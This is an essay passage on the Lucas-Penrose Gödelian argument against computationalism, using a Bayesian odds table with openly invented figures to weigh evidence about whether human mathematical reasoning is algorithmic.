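Lucas said in 1990 that he was increasingly persuaded he was not entirely wrong, because his critics disagreed so widely about where his argument failed. That disagreement is some reason to recheck the criticisms. But an argument can have several faults, and one that uses words like "prove" and "consistent" loosely can fail in a different place on each reading.

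Robert Wilensky, a computer scientist at Berkeley, came close to making the opposite mistake. He noted that we have no proof that seeing, walking or using language is beyond ordinary computation, and concluded that there appeared to be no reason to expect computational limits to make AI difficult. He was right that theorems about arithmetic give no such reason. But the lack of a proof that something is impossible does not show that it is possible, just as refuting Lucas's argument does not establish computationalism.

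The more likely success would have been if one side were right, the more a failure counts against that side. Failing to find a lost key in a small, tidy drawer is better evidence that the key isn't there than failing to find it in a large field. If we make the same comparison for minds, we no longer need to decide which side has the burden of proof.

### Updating the odds

Bayes's rule says how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses:

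new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence on the first hypothesis ÷ its probability on the second).

The first hypothesis is that some algorithm reproduces human mathematical reasoning, and the second is that none does. Suppose Ann starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of an algorithm, a probability of 80%, and Ben starts with odds of 1 to 4, or 20%. The numbers below are invented to show how the rule works, and each row applies separately to the starting odds.

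| Evidence | Probability if some algorithm does | Probability if none does | Ann's new odds | Ben's new odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians accept the Gödel sentence of PA | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4 to 1 (80%) | 1 to 4 (20%) |
| Nobody finds a sound proof from Gödel's theorem that no algorithm does | 1 | 0.8 | 5 to 1 (83%) | 5 to 16 (24%) |
| AI systems solve famous open problems in mathematics | 0.6 | 0.3 | 8 to 1 (89%) | 1 to 2 (33%) |
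| Scientists confirm a non-computable law and show that it affects which neurons fire | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1 to 5 (17%) | 1 to 80 (1%) |

In the first row, both hypotheses make the evidence equally likely, so even a thousand such observations would leave Ann and Ben with the odds they started with. Gödel's theorem is also neutral, since it is true whether or not the mind is computable. It can count against computationalism only when combined with a further premise, such as that we know our own reasoning to be sound, and Ann and Ben would then have to assess that premise.

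The second row shows why the failure of Lucas's and Penrose's arguments deserves only a little weight. If some algorithm matches us, nobody can find a sound proof that none does, so the probability of failure is 1. If no algorithm matches us, a proof might still not exist, or people might not have found it yet. The more confident we are that someone would have found a proof by now in that case, the more its absence counts.

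Penrose would reject some of these numbers, because he thinks we would be much less likely to accept Gödel sentences readily if we were algorithms. But he would then need to explain why a program that learned mathematics as we do would be less likely to accept them. Arguing about that is more useful than arguing about who has the burden of proof. The last row shows that strong evidence could overcome even a large initial disagreement.

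### What could justify the starting odds?

Ann might appeal to the record of physics. Physicists have tested many laws, and the ones that describe atoms, chemicals and electrical signals appear to be computable for all practical purposes. This is a good reason to expect the laws that matter in the brain to be computable too.

The record may be biased, however, because physicists prefer theories that let them calculate results to compare with experiments. Turing warned against generalising from a limited sample when he discussed people who had seen only crude machines and concluded that no machine could be creative or friendly. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English. Ann's sample is far better than theirs, but it does not include a theory of what happens between the quantum and everyday scales, which is where Penrose expects to find something non-computable.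 The record is good reason to favour computable physics, but not to be certain of it.

Ann might also say that her view is simpler, since it needs no new law and no special mechanism in neurons. Penrose claims simplicity for his side too, arguing that an algorithm that could produce all the mathematics we know would have to be incredibly complicated, whereas mathematical insights are, at root, "exceedingly simple".

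They are measuring different things. Simple rules can produce complicated results, as they do in the weather, so a computationalist can propose short laws of physics or a short learning procedure from which the complicated algorithm develops. It is hard to judge how simple Penrose's hypothesis is until somebody writes down the non-computable law. For now, simplicity favours Ann, though a new theory that explained both quantum collapse and thought might change that.

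Ben might start from the experience of insight. A hidden algorithm would probably produce the same experience, so having it should not much change the odds he gives computationalism. He could still treat the experience as a basic fact about his mind that any theory has to respect, and set his starting odds accordingly. But then he should not count it again as new evidence against computationalism.
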